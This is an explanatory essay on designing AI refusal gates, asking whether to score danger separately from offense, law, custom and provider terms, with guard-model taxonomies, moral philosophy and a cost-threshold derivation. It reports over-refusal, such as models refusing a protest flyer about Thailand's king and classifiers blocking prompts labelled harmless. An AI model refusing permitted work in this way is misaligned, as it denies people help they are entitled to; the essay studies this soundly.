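# Should an AI system's refusal decision separate preventing harm from enforcing norms?

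## What a refusal gate decides

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude does not answer every request. The refusal gate is the step that determines whether it will answer. The gate is sometimes a separate program and sometimes only a disposition the model acquired in training. Either way, the gate that blocks help with weapons may also block slurs, pornography, insults to a monarch and attempts to copy the AI company's product, and the reasons for those refusals have little in common.

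A designer can build a refusal gate in two ways. A single-score gate produces one number or verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". A decomposed gate makes separate judgments, such as how dangerous an answer would be and whose laws, if any, it would break. It combines them only when it chooses an action. The question is whether designers should use decomposed gates, so that preventing harm and enforcing norms stay separate until that last step.

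### Where a refusal comes from

One source of refusals is the model's own training. The company rewards the model for helping with permitted requests and declining forbidden ones, and the model then writes its own refusals as ordinary text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the older form of this training, in which the model learned either to help fully or to refuse outright. That worked badly for subjects like biology, where an outline may be harmless but a detailed protocol may not be. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", which train the model to help as much as the policy permits, based on the content of the answer rather than a guess at the user's intent.

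The other sources are guard models, separate models that label text for the gate. One guard model may read the prompt and another the response. Anthropic runs both kinds of check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to catch help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. To save compute, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) works in two stages. A lightweight probe on the guarded model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a slower classifier. In a month-long trial on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of requests.

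Many guard models that check responses need the complete text before they can judge it, but a chatbot shows its answer while still writing it. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba presents a variant that checks each fragment as it appears. A refusal can therefore arrive halfway through an answer. In its developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic tells developers to discard any text that came before the refusal.

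Users can sometimes see whether the system or the model refused their request. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the user gets an error message or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes a sentence declining. Published refusal rates often combine the two. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted them separately by sending 7,664 prompts from public test collections to six models and reading the providers' response codes. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the provider's input classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790. Of the 794, 517 came from collections whose compilers had labelled the prompts harmless. On the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the input classifier stopped no prompts and the model itself refused 1,990.

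Retraining Opus 5 to refuse less would therefore leave half of those refusals in place. These proportions do not carry over to everyday use, because test collections are full of prompts chosen because they look alarming. That is most of the reason the classifier on Opus 5 stopped 10.4% of Jordan's prompts while the one on Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of real traffic. The two figures also come from different models and, probably, classifiers of different breadth.

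### Label, score, threshold, action

People treat four different things as one when they talk about what a gate "decided". OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free classifier that developers can call, has an example that shows the differences. The classifier receives a single frame from a war film and labels it "violence", which covers any content depicting death, violence or physical injury. It also gives the label a score of 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1.

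That score is the classifier's confidence that the frame contains violence, not an 86% chance that the picture will lead to an injury or a measure of how gruesome it is. The classifier gave a separate label, graphic violence, a score of 0.38 and did not flag it. A threshold is the score above which a gate acts, whether by refusing, warning, answering in part, or sending the case to a human reviewer. OpenAI supplies a yes-or-no flag but advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. A refusal can also set off the flag if it mentions the harmful thing requested.

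Different organizations can supply the parts of a refusal gate. The Coral Project makes comment software for news sites, and one of its plugins fetches a toxicity score from Google. The news site sets the threshold, which is 0.8 by default. If a comment scores above it, the plugin warns the commenter and rejects the comment. A reader who complains about a rejected comment may object to Google's score, the news site's threshold, or the choice to reject the comment rather than, say, hold it for review.

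The range of actions a gate can take has also grown since gates became part of chatbots. When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic's developer interface attaches a reason code, a machine-readable label for the rule or category behind the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio". For some categories, it also offers a fallback in which a less capable model takes the flagged request and may answer it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the Astra model's release, announced that accounts the company assesses as higher risk would face stricter limits on cybersecurity help. Two users could then send the same words and get different results, even when everyone agrees on what the words mean.

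The modern history of these systems starts with the toxicity score that Coral uses. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. It offered separate scores for threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers and found that later work typically kept only the toxicity score and chose its own threshold. Jigsaw had scaled that score against an artificial collection that was half toxic, so 0.8 had no fixed meaning in any real comment section. Researchers nonetheless used it to filter the training text of language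 models and then to grade the results. Guard models built for chatbots, among them Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, appeared from 2023. They classify prompts and responses, and the Qwen team criticised them for typically returning only "safe" or "unsafe". Developers train classifiers of the older type on thousands of labelled examples, without giving them the written rules behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the release of a newer type of model, which takes a written policy along with the text and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so developers can change a rule by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. It is slower, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Ready-made policies followed, starting with a set for teenage users in OpenAI's *Helping developers build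 safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Jigsaw will shut Perspective down at the end of this month, on December 31, 2026, and is offering no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Five grounds and two errors

A ground is the kind of reason behind a gate's refusal. Danger is the chance that answering contributes to injury or loss, weighted by its severity, so a tiny chance of an epidemic can count for more than a high chance of a sprained ankle. Offense concerns content that people find insulting, obscene or degrading, whether or not any injury follows. Illegality is conflict with the law of a particular jurisdiction, which must be named for illegality to count as a ground. Local custom is what a community, culture or workplace expects but the law does not require. The provider's own terms are contract rules that protect the AI company's interests,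 such as a ban on using its model to build a competing one.

Of the five grounds for refusal, only danger concerns preventing harm as such. Refusing on any of the other four is norm compliance, because it makes the answer conform to standards of taste, a statute, local expectations or a contract. The distinction is not always clear, since legislators forbid many things because they are dangerous, and a request can fall under several grounds at once.

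A gate can fail by refusing too much or too little. Researchers usually define over-refusal as rejecting harmless queries that superficially resemble harmful ones. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) uses this definition, which goes back to Röttger and colleagues in 2024. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) includes the stock example of a player asking how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. This definition is too narrow for a gate that also enforces norms. It works better to define over-refusal as refusing a request that the applicable policy allows. Counting over-refusals then requires specifying whose policy applies. For example, a children's homework app is right to refuse to write a love scene, but the same refusal on a site for romance novelists is an over-refusal.

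Missed harm is the opposite failure, in which the system answers a request that the gate should have refused because of danger. The term deliberately excludes failures to enforce norms. If an operator bans filthy jokes and the gate lets one through, that is an enforcement failure but not missed harm.

### Five requests

Five requests illustrate different grounds for refusal. A user asks how to grow a disease-causing microbe. A comedy writer wants a crude ethnic joke for a character in a script. An activist asks for a protest flyer against the king of Thailand. An adult asks for erotica about adults. A developer asks the model to print its hidden reasoning, which many current models produce before answering and which the company shows only in summary or not at all.

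The table gives the grounds on which a gate could plausibly refuse each of them. These are judgments, and several are debatable.

| Request | Danger | Offense | Illegality | Local custom | Provider's own terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing a pathogen | Main ground | No | Where the law restricts work with the organism | No | No |
| Crude ethnic joke for a script | Slight; it could feed harassment | Main ground | Under some countries' hate-speech laws | Depends on audience and workplace | No |
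| Flyer against the king of Thailand | Arrest of whoever hands it out | To people who revere the king | In Thailand | Deference to the monarchy | No |
| Erotica for adults | Slight, unless a child may be reading | Main ground | Where the law bans it or requires age checks | Depends on product and workplace | No |
| Printing hidden reasoning | Little or none | No | No | No | Main ground |

A single-score gate could return "unsafe" for all five rows and log them identically, but different facts should change the verdict in each row. For the pathogen, it matters whether the person works in a suitable laboratory; for the joke, that a comedian wants it for a character; for the flyer, where the activist lives; and for the erotica, who is reading. None of these facts is relevant to the request for hidden reasoning. Anthropic's classifiers refuse that request under the code "reasoning_extraction",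 probably because a rival could train a model on the output, and the company advises asking for a short explanation of the answer instead.

The refusal to write a flyer about Thailand's king is the hardest to interpret from outside the model. It comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten commercial models by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused the request and cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch, although the testers were in Australia. In another exchange about protest material, Claude Opus 4 mostly cited danger, saying the text might put people at risk or raise tensions. The label "unsafe" would cover both replies, even though one cites a law and the other cites mostly harm. Fortune (2026) reported from the same test that Claude Sonnet 4 refused the flyer about the Thai king all five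 times and wrote one about Britain's Charles III all five times. Naming one king rather than the other doesn't make a leaflet itself more dangerous, so the difference came from Thai law or custom, an estimate of the risk of arrest in Bangkok, or something in the training data that had the same effect, and the refusals alone don't show which.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that a guard model's bare verdict is enough to block a request but not to run a product, because operators need to know why the model flagged the request. Its model therefore adds a policy category and a confidence level to each verdict. An operator can then automatically block a clear case of cyber abuse and send a doubtful request, such as one for regulated professional advice, to a person. Reason codes can still be coarse. Anthropic's codes would mark the pathogen "bio", but the joke, the flyer and the erotica, if its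 classifiers stopped them at all, would presumably share the catch-all code "general_harms" or carry no code.

Four criteria are useful for comparing the two designs. The most obvious is over-refusal, which should be measured alongside missed harm because a gate that allows every request never over-refuses. OpenAI reported improvements on both when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Auditability is how well someone with access to the records can establish which rule caused a refusal and whether the gate applied it correctly. Recourse is what a refused user can do in response, such as learn the reason, reword the request or contest the decision. Customization is how far a deployer (a business or developer that builds a product on someone else's model) can change what the gate refuses on one ground without affecting what it refuses on others. Neither deployers nor users can switch off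 a set of restrictions called the fixed floor.

A single score has advantages by these criteria. It takes little compute, has only one threshold to tune, and reveals less to someone probing the gate for weak spots. Each additional judgment also adds a chance of error. The case for splitting the score therefore depends first on whether people and models can distinguish the grounds for refusal with any consistency.

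## Whether danger, offense, law and custom can be told apart

Philosophers and psychologists were debating whether danger, offense, law and custom can be told apart long before software could refuse requests. Philosophers of law asked which acts a state may punish, and developmental psychologists asked whether small children see a difference between hitting a classmate and wearing pajamas to school. Designers of AI refusal systems can draw on both debates, though neither is settled.

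### Who can waive a rule

The best-known dividing line is John Stuart Mill's "harm principle." In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that people may interfere with someone's freedom against his will only to prevent harm to others. He applied the principle to both legal punishment and the pressure of public opinion. Neither disgust at a man's conduct nor concern for his own good justifies interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* notes that the principle gives the state no reason to stop even a gladiatorial contest fought by volunteers before an audience that chose to come.

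The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a version of Mill's principle in four volumes between 1984 and 1990, and added a separate principle for offense. He argued that preventing serious offense to other people is also a good reason for a criminal ban, if the ban is probably necessary and would probably work. He deliberately made this second principle weaker, because almost everything offends somebody and an unrestricted version would allow most of the bans that Mill's principle ruled out. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*, Feinberg therefore required that the conduct violate someone's rights and cause a state of mind that everyone dislikes, such as disgust. He also asked how easily people could avoid the offending thing. In *Regulating offense, nurturing offense*, Simpson accepts Feinberg's premise that being offended can restrict a person's liberty,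 much as a nuisance does, but resists the conclusion that the law may regulate conduct for being offensive.

Whether people can avoid offensive material matters a good deal for a chatbot. When an adult asks for erotica, she is its only audience at that moment, so there is hardly anyone to offend until she publishes the text or the product shows it to somebody else. A home-grown pathogen, however, might infect people who were never part of the conversation.

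None of this binds an AI company directly, because a company that declines to write a joke has not punished anyone, and the comedian can still write it himself. The habit of asking what kind of reason is behind a restriction does carry over, but even Mill's successors disagree about which kinds count. H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, thought that offense and harm to oneself could sometimes justify legal interference. His colleague Joseph Raz rejected offense as a reason but sometimes allowed harm to oneself. Mill, Hart and Raz all opposed "legal moralism", the view that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason to ban it. Its most famous defender, the English judge Patrick Devlin, thought that a society could enforce its shared morality and that the strength of the belief mattered more than its quality. An AI system that refuses a request purely because of local custom is closer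 to Devlin's position than to Mill's.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel tested a similar distinction experimentally in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how a child hears about some misbehavior and is asked whether it was wrong and why. The child is also asked whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country. Turiel classed a judgment as moral if the child said the act would still be wrong in both cases, and as conventional if the child said it would be wrong in neither. Most children draw the distinction by their fourth birthday. For example, they judge that pushing someone off a swing is wrong whatever the principal says, because it hurts, but that chewing gum in class is fine once the teacher allows it.

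The question about permission is the useful one for a gate because it identifies who can waive the rule. If a gate refuses because the answer would displease or disobey somebody, that person's agreement removes the reason for refusing. But if it refuses because the answer may get somebody injured, permission from anyone other than that person does not make the injury less likely.

The five grounds for refusal differ in who can waive them. Anthropic can waive its own ban on printing hidden reasoning, and a firm that runs a workplace assistant can waive its rule against swearing. The audience for a crude joke can waive the offense by choosing to hear it, or a deployer can waive it on behalf of adults who signed up for such humor. Only Thailand's lawmakers can waive its lèse-majesté law. Nobody involved can waive danger to third parties. A person might accept a risk to herself, but nobody can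 ask, for example, everyone who would catch a disease. Mill and Feinberg would let a competent adult accept danger to herself, but Hart sometimes would not.

The same question clarifies the case of the flyer against the Thai king. If Thailand repealed the law that bans it, the risk of arrest would disappear, whereas a pathogen would be just as infectious after any change in the law. Part of the flyer's apparent danger therefore comes from the law, and a system that recorded it only as "danger" would still refuse in Sydney, where the police would ignore the flyer.

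Turiel designed his test to find out how a person classifies a rule. It does not show whether that classification is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes researchers for sometimes assuming that it does. A designer who uses the test is deciding who has authority over what, and has to defend that decision on its merits.

### Harm is not a purely factual matter

Danger is hard to treat as a purely technical question, separate from the political questions raised by offense, law and custom, because harm is hard to define without moral judgment. Feinberg considered a purely empirical notion of harm but gave it up. He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful act. He needed the word "wrongful" because many setbacks don't justify intervention, such as when a professional loses a tennis final or a shop closes because its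 rival sells something better. Raz defined harm as the reduction of a person's prospects, but that definition doesn't easily explain why brief pain is harmful or how anyone can harm an animal.

A gate runs into the same difficulty as soon as it counts "injury or loss" as danger. An advertising campaign that ruins a competitor causes a loss, and a gate that scored only losses would refuse many ordinary business-school assignments. Deciding which losses count is a value judgment, though a different one from deciding what shocks people. The central cases don't depend on which losses count, because killing, beating and stealing are harmful on any ordinary understanding of the word.

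Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, poses a more awkward challenge by treating some of what looks like offense as harm. He agrees with Mill that hurt feelings are no ground for a law. A newspaper cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist may cause great distress, but Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) places it outside the law's reach. His *Dignity and Defamation* (2010) describes a published claim that all Muslims are terrorists as an attack on their dignity, meaning their standing as equal members of society. When that standing is secure, people can leave home without expecting to be humiliated or attacked, and nobody has to put up a sign saying that they are welcome. Waldron regards this assurance as a public good, like clean air, and thinks hateful posters erode it. He recalls the trial of a man who had covered the streets of Leamington Spa, an English town, with posters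 depicting Black Britons as apes.

Waldron argues that private acts "can add up to an impression that matters", even if no single poster injures anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* cites testimony in which targets of such speech also describe its harms as cumulative.

Any gate that scores requests one at a time has trouble with harm that accumulates. One published copy of a hateful joke does almost no harm, so its danger score is close to zero. But a gate applies a rule, and a rule that lets one comedian have the joke lets everyone have it, so the score ought to reflect the harm of a very large number of copies. If the harms simply add up, the total may already matter. If Waldron is right, the harm could be greater than that sum, because at some point the copies together change the public environment.

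How much of this applies to a chatbot depends on a premise stated in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, that public hate speech undermines the assurance. Waldron worries most about what people print and paste up, and much less about an epithet somebody mutters. A joke in a draft script isn't public in that way. The premise is also an empirical claim about how the effects of speech accumulate. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* asks why only the bad effects should accumulate, since a long series of respectful encounters ought to build assurance in the same way. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain about the size of the effect, though it doesn't show that the effect is zero. These points give a designer reason to ask whether the user means to publish, and to estimate the danger of a rule as well as that of a single answer.

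Waldron needs the line between harm and offense as much as Feinberg does, but he draws it in a different place. He concedes that the line is delicate. Someone who sees a racist poster feels fear, insult, anger and shame all at once, and Waldron thinks that separating these feelings is often pointless, but that it is important to try here.

### Where people disagree

The psychologists' disagreement with Turiel also matters in practice when a company asks ordinary people to label content. In 1987 Richard Shweder and two colleagues asked Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, in eastern India, and Christians and Jews in Chicago to judge a list of acts. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a son getting a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, but the Indians thought it a serious wrong, and their answers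 suggested they saw it as a moral one. The Indians felt the same about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week.

Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Indian participants believed that the son's chicken dinner would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that eating fish would stir the widow's desires and lead to great suffering, so in their view both acts had victims. This reply preserves Turiel's theory but makes a danger score harder to build, because whether the chicken dinner is a danger or a breach of custom now depends on whose account of cause and effect the gate is built on.

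Jonathan Haidt then looked for acts that everyone would agree had no victim. In his stories, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Haidt asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was hurt, whether someone should stop or punish the act, and whether it would be wrong in a country where it was customary. People in Recife, the poorest of the three cities, treated these acts as moral wrongs more often than people in Philadelphia did. Social class made a larger difference than the city. But Haidt never asked Turiel's question about permission, and Turiel's school does not accept punishment as a sign of a moral judgment, since people also punish breaches of convention. Two later studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked about both harm and permission for acts such as cleaning a toilet with the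 national flag. Many participants said that nobody was harmed and that the act would be wrong no matter who allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes the cross-cultural question as open.

These studies found harmless acts that people judged wrong even when they were permitted. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) looked for the reverse, harmful acts that people judge acceptable when they are permitted. Earlier experiments had used only schoolyard examples of harm, even when the subjects were imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online and gave each one a story in two versions. In six of the nine stories, an authority allowed the act in one version and banned it in the other.

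| Act in the story | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when banned |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission changed the answers a lot, but it is less clear that people thought it made the injury harmless. In the military story, most of the army believes that the rough treatment prepares trainees for what they may face later, so permission to continue also suggests that the abuse does some good. A sergeant who continues against orders is also being disobedient, as well as hurting trainees. In the prisoner and hair-pulling stories, more than four in five participants condemned the act even when the authorities allowed it. The order of the two versions also affected the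 answers in most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues admit they can't easily interpret this effect.

The experiments do little to undermine the waiver test as a rule that a designer sets. But they count against using polls to find the boundary between harm and norms, because raters will treat some taboos as if nobody could waive them and some injuries as if a principal could. If a deployer switches off a rule about the flag, for example, some users will think it had no right to.

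People who label data for AI systems bring these differences with them. Compilers of safety datasets commonly collect a few ratings for each item and keep only the majority view, which hides any pattern in who dissented. DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google released in 2023, keeps the individual ratings. Dozens of people of known age, gender and ethnicity rated each chatbot conversation, answering separate questions about harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. Aroyo and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds, including where in the world they lived, influenced what they considered safe. A designer who sees only the majority label cannot tell one careless rater from a split between communities. These cases call for different treatment, because a split suggests that the label reflects a norm.

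Raters may also be answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Renée Bolinger's distinction between three senses in which a slur can be offensive: the audience actually took offense, the words warranted offense, or it was reasonable for the audience to take offense given what it knew. A foreigner who uses a slur without knowing what it means does not warrant offense, but it is reasonable for the person he addresses to take it. If a form asks only "Is this offensive?", a yes could refer to any of the three senses.

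Developers of recent guard models have left most of the labelling to larger language models, but labels still conflict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model from Alibaba, combined public safety datasets, each with its own implicit standard. When the team relabelled everything under one policy, some samples flipped between safe and unsafe, and the team dropped conflicting samples, about 10% of the data. Dropping them gives a model more consistent labels to learn from, but it may also remove the cases in which one compiler applied a norm that another did not share. A decomposed gate most needs to learn about those cases.

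*SingGuard* (Bai, He, Li and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026) checked machine-made labels at two levels, first whether a sample was safe and then which category it belonged to. The team discarded samples that failed the first check and set aside as hard cases those that failed only the second. The labelling models therefore agreed that some items were unsafe but disagreed about their category. The team's ensemble of models matched human labels on safety with over 0.9 accuracy, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a similar figure for its own ensemble. Both figures measure accuracy on safety only, not on category.

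The Qwen team trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Where the models' verdicts conflicted, the team attached a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as either safe or unsafe. The label doesn't show whether a case was close because the danger was uncertain or because tastes differ.

### What the category lists sort by

A guard model that returns a category along with its verdict may be partway to a decomposed gate, depending on what its categories have in common. The table below sorts the main categories of five lists, two of which are introduced here. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes the list of twelve hazards behind recent versions of Meta's Llama Guard. *YuFeng-XGuard* uses nine dimensions with 28 categories from an earlier benchmark called S-Eval.

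A category goes under "danger" if nearly everything in it matters because somebody may suffer injury or loss, and under "norm" if nearly everything in it matters for another reason. It goes in the last column if its contents matter for a mix of reasons. Some of these placements are arguable.

| List | Mainly danger | Mainly a norm | Several grounds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Suicide and self-harm; personal information | Copyright (law) | Violent; non-violent illegal acts; sexual content; unethical acts; politically sensitive topics |
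| MLCommons | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; indiscriminate weapons; suicide and self-harm; privacy; specialized advice | Intellectual property (law); sexual content (offense, custom) | Non-violent crimes; defamation; hate |
| OpenAI moderation | Self-harm; sexual content involving minors; threatening hate; threatening harassment; violent wrongdoing | Sexual content (offense); graphic violence (offense) | Violence; hate; harassment; illicit advice |
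| SingGuard | None | Agent safety (provider's own terms) | Sexual content; crime and public safety; unethical behavior; cybersecurity and information manipulation; politically sensitive content; animal abuse |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Physical and mental health; data privacy; cybersecurity; inappropriate suggestions | Ethics and morality (custom) | Crimes and illegal activities; hate speech; extremism; risks involving minors |

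Two categories do not fit in the table. Qwen3Guard's "jailbreak" category covers attempts to override a model's instructions, a method someone could use to get anything from a bomb recipe to an obscene poem. SingGuard's eighth dimension, "benign", does not describe a violation.

The last column is full because the lists sort mostly by topic. The clearest case is Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts", which covers threats, insults, offensive language, defamation, extremism, misinformation and anything else that is legal but "still considered unethical". The definition doesn't say who must consider it unethical. A threat is a danger to the person who receives it, an insult is an offense, and defamation is a matter for a particular country's courts, but the guard model gives all three the same label. "Violent" in the same list covers both instructions for making weapons and depictions of violence, so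 the war film frame that OpenAI's classifier labelled would share a category with bomb-making instructions. "Sexual content" ranges from any sexual description of a person, which is a question of taste, to rape and sexual slavery, where the content may be evidence of a crime.

Qwen3Guard and SingGuard both have a category for politically sensitive material, but they define it on different grounds. Qwen3Guard's category covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures that risk deceiving the public or causing social harm, which is close to danger. SingGuard's also covers advocacy of fundamental change to a political system and "malicious caricature" of leaders, and it puts protests in the same risk type as riots. A truthful flyer against the Thai king falls outside Qwen3Guard's definition but probably within SingGuard's. A deployer who switched from Qwen3Guard to SingGuard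 might expect no change because the category names are similar, but would start refusing a kind of speech that many democracies protect.

YuFeng-XGuard enforces morality the most explicitly. Its "Social Ethics" category covers breaches of widely accepted moral standards, such as cheating and extreme selfishness. The category reflects an idea similar to Devlin's view that the law may enforce a society's shared morality.

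Some lists separate offense from danger in places. OpenAI's does so roughly, by dividing hate and harassment into ordinary kinds and threatening kinds that also involve violence or serious harm. MLCommons puts sexual content and specialized advice in a group of "contextual" hazards, whose harm depends on the setting. But that group includes both love scenes, which a romance publisher has the authority to allow, and bad medical advice, such as a wrong dose, which is unsafe no matter who permits it.

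The problem may only be that these lists are short. SingGuard is a good test of this, with 8 dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 fine-grained risk types, or 7 dimensions and 26 categories without "benign". The extra detail seems to help at first. The five requests from the previous section would probably fall into five different dimensions: the pathogen in crime and public safety, the ethnic joke in unethical behavior, the flyer in politics, the erotica in sexual content, and the hidden reasoning in agent safety. One level down, SingGuard separates adult sexual content from sexual crimes and exploitation, a distinction missing from the broad label "sexual content".

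That tidy result depends heavily on the choice of requests, since each of the five has a different topic. The hierarchy does much worse on pairs that share a topic but differ in the ground for refusal. Insults and threats sit in one second-level category, and gore and the spreading of superstition also share one. Even at the lowest level, a single entry for attacks on political figures covers insults, caricature and personal threats, so a cartoon of a prime minister and a message promising to kill him could get the same label.

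Animal abuse shows why subdividing categories further cannot fully separate danger from custom. Devlin and Hart both supported laws against cruelty to animals, Devlin because it is morally wrong and Hart because animals suffer. SingGuard divides the subject by whether the species is protected and whether the cruelty is for entertainment, but more detail about species would not settle their disagreement. Whether the category belongs under danger or custom depends on whether an animal's suffering counts as injury, which a designer has to decide and write down.

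*SingGuard* returns a verdict and one triggered category or rule for each piece of content. If the comedian's joke is crude and also contains a veiled threat against a neighbor, the output will omit one of the two. A decomposed gate needs a separate answer to each question, even when that answer is "no".

SingGuard reports that checking content against one category and its rules at a time is more reliable than asking the model to choose among all the categories in one prompt, because unrelated rules interfere with each other. This is another reason to keep the categories separate, but running thirty checks separately takes thirty runs of the model. SingGuard instead puts the content and all the rules into one input and gives each rule access to the content but not to the other rules, so the model can answer all of them in a single pass. With 30 active rules, this made the smallest SingGuard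 model more than five times faster than running the checks separately. Asking several questions about a request therefore need not take several times as long, which weakens one of the practical arguments for a single score.

The technique works with any questions a designer chooses, and so far the questions have been about topics. A designer could replace "Is this hate?" with "Could this get someone hurt?", "Would the intended audience object?" and "Does it break the law where the user lives?" An operator can learn from the label "hate" what the comedian's joke is about. But whether a producer may approve the joke for the show depends on the ground for refusing it, which even eighty more topic labels would not identify.

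## One threshold or several

A gate that assesses danger and offense separately must still produce one action. A designer could therefore skip the separate assessments and train the gate to output a single number, as long as some threshold on that number divides the requests it should refuse from those it should answer. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

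### What the mistakes cost

Let p be the probability that the gate should refuse a request. If the gate refuses a request that was fine, the loss is c_false, which covers the user's wasted time and the chance that she goes elsewhere. If it answers a request it should have refused, the loss is c_miss. Correct decisions have zero loss.

Refusing is a mistake only when the request was fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_false. The expected cost of answering is p × c_miss. The gate should refuse when answering would cost more:

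p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

Elkan derived a more general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it in the form above. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a designer has to say how many wrong refusals would be as bad as one missed harm, but doesn't have to put a price on an injury.

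The threshold can be far below one half, so it can make sense to refuse a request that is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that blocks card payments. His illustrative figures imply that the bank should block a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. Dangers also differ in severity, but the example below treats them as equally severe.

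Suppose a designer assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong refusal, 99 to a missed danger, and 1 to a missed offense. The danger threshold is then 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01, and the offense threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. These numbers are invented, but any designer who thinks injuries are much worse than insults will get thresholds that are far apart.

Suppose request A, perhaps the comedy writer's ethnic joke, has a danger of 0.001 and an offense of 0.2. Request B, perhaps a polite question about growing a microbe, has a danger of 0.1 and no offense. The gate should answer A because it is below both thresholds, and refuse B because its danger is ten times the danger threshold.

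A gate with a single score for the probability of "anything unsafe" cannot answer the joke (A) and refuse the microbe request (B), because it scores A higher than B. If no request can be both dangerous and offensive, A scores 0.201 and B scores 0.1. With a threshold below 0.1, the gate refuses both requests. With a threshold above 0.201, it answers both. With a threshold in between, it refuses A and answers B.

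### One number with the right weights

The trouble with that score is that it counts an insult and an injury equally. A single number can take the costs into account. Answering a request costs 99 × danger + 1 × offense on average, and refusing it costs 1 × (1 − danger − offense). Answering is therefore the more expensive choice when

100 × danger + 2 × offense > 1

Request A scores 0.5 on this scale and request B scores 10, so a threshold of 1 gets both right.

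In some cases, the weighted score gives better decisions than two separate thresholds. Request C has a danger of 0.008 and an offense of 0.3, so it falls below both thresholds and would be answered. But its weighted score of 1.4 leads to a refusal, which has the lower loss (0.69 against 1.09) because two moderate reasons to refuse add up. A designer who knows all the losses could train a model to output this score directly, without examining its components. This is a good design for a company that runs its own chatbot under one policy and only needs it to answer or refuse.

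A single combined score stops being a good design when someone else wants different weights. Suppose request D has a danger of 0.015 and no offense, while request E has an offense of 0.75 and no danger. Both score 1.5. A comedy site whose audience signed up for crude jokes would give offense no weight, so it should answer E and still refuse D. If the site receives only the combined score, it can't tell the two requests apart, and raising its threshold enough to allow E would also allow D.

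The most developed single-number design has the same limit. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained *FlexGuard*, a guard model that scores the severity of a prompt or response from 0 to 100. A strict deployment refuses at 20, a moderate one at 40 and a loose one at 60, and FlexGuard handles such changes in strictness better than the guard models they compared it with. They motivate the design with the social network X, which permits labelled adult content, and some Reddit communities, which don't. But a deployer who raises FlexGuard's threshold to allow adult content also allows more severe violence. FlexGuard also outputs a category, so a deployer could set a separate threshold for each one, but that would be a decomposed gate, although one split by topic.

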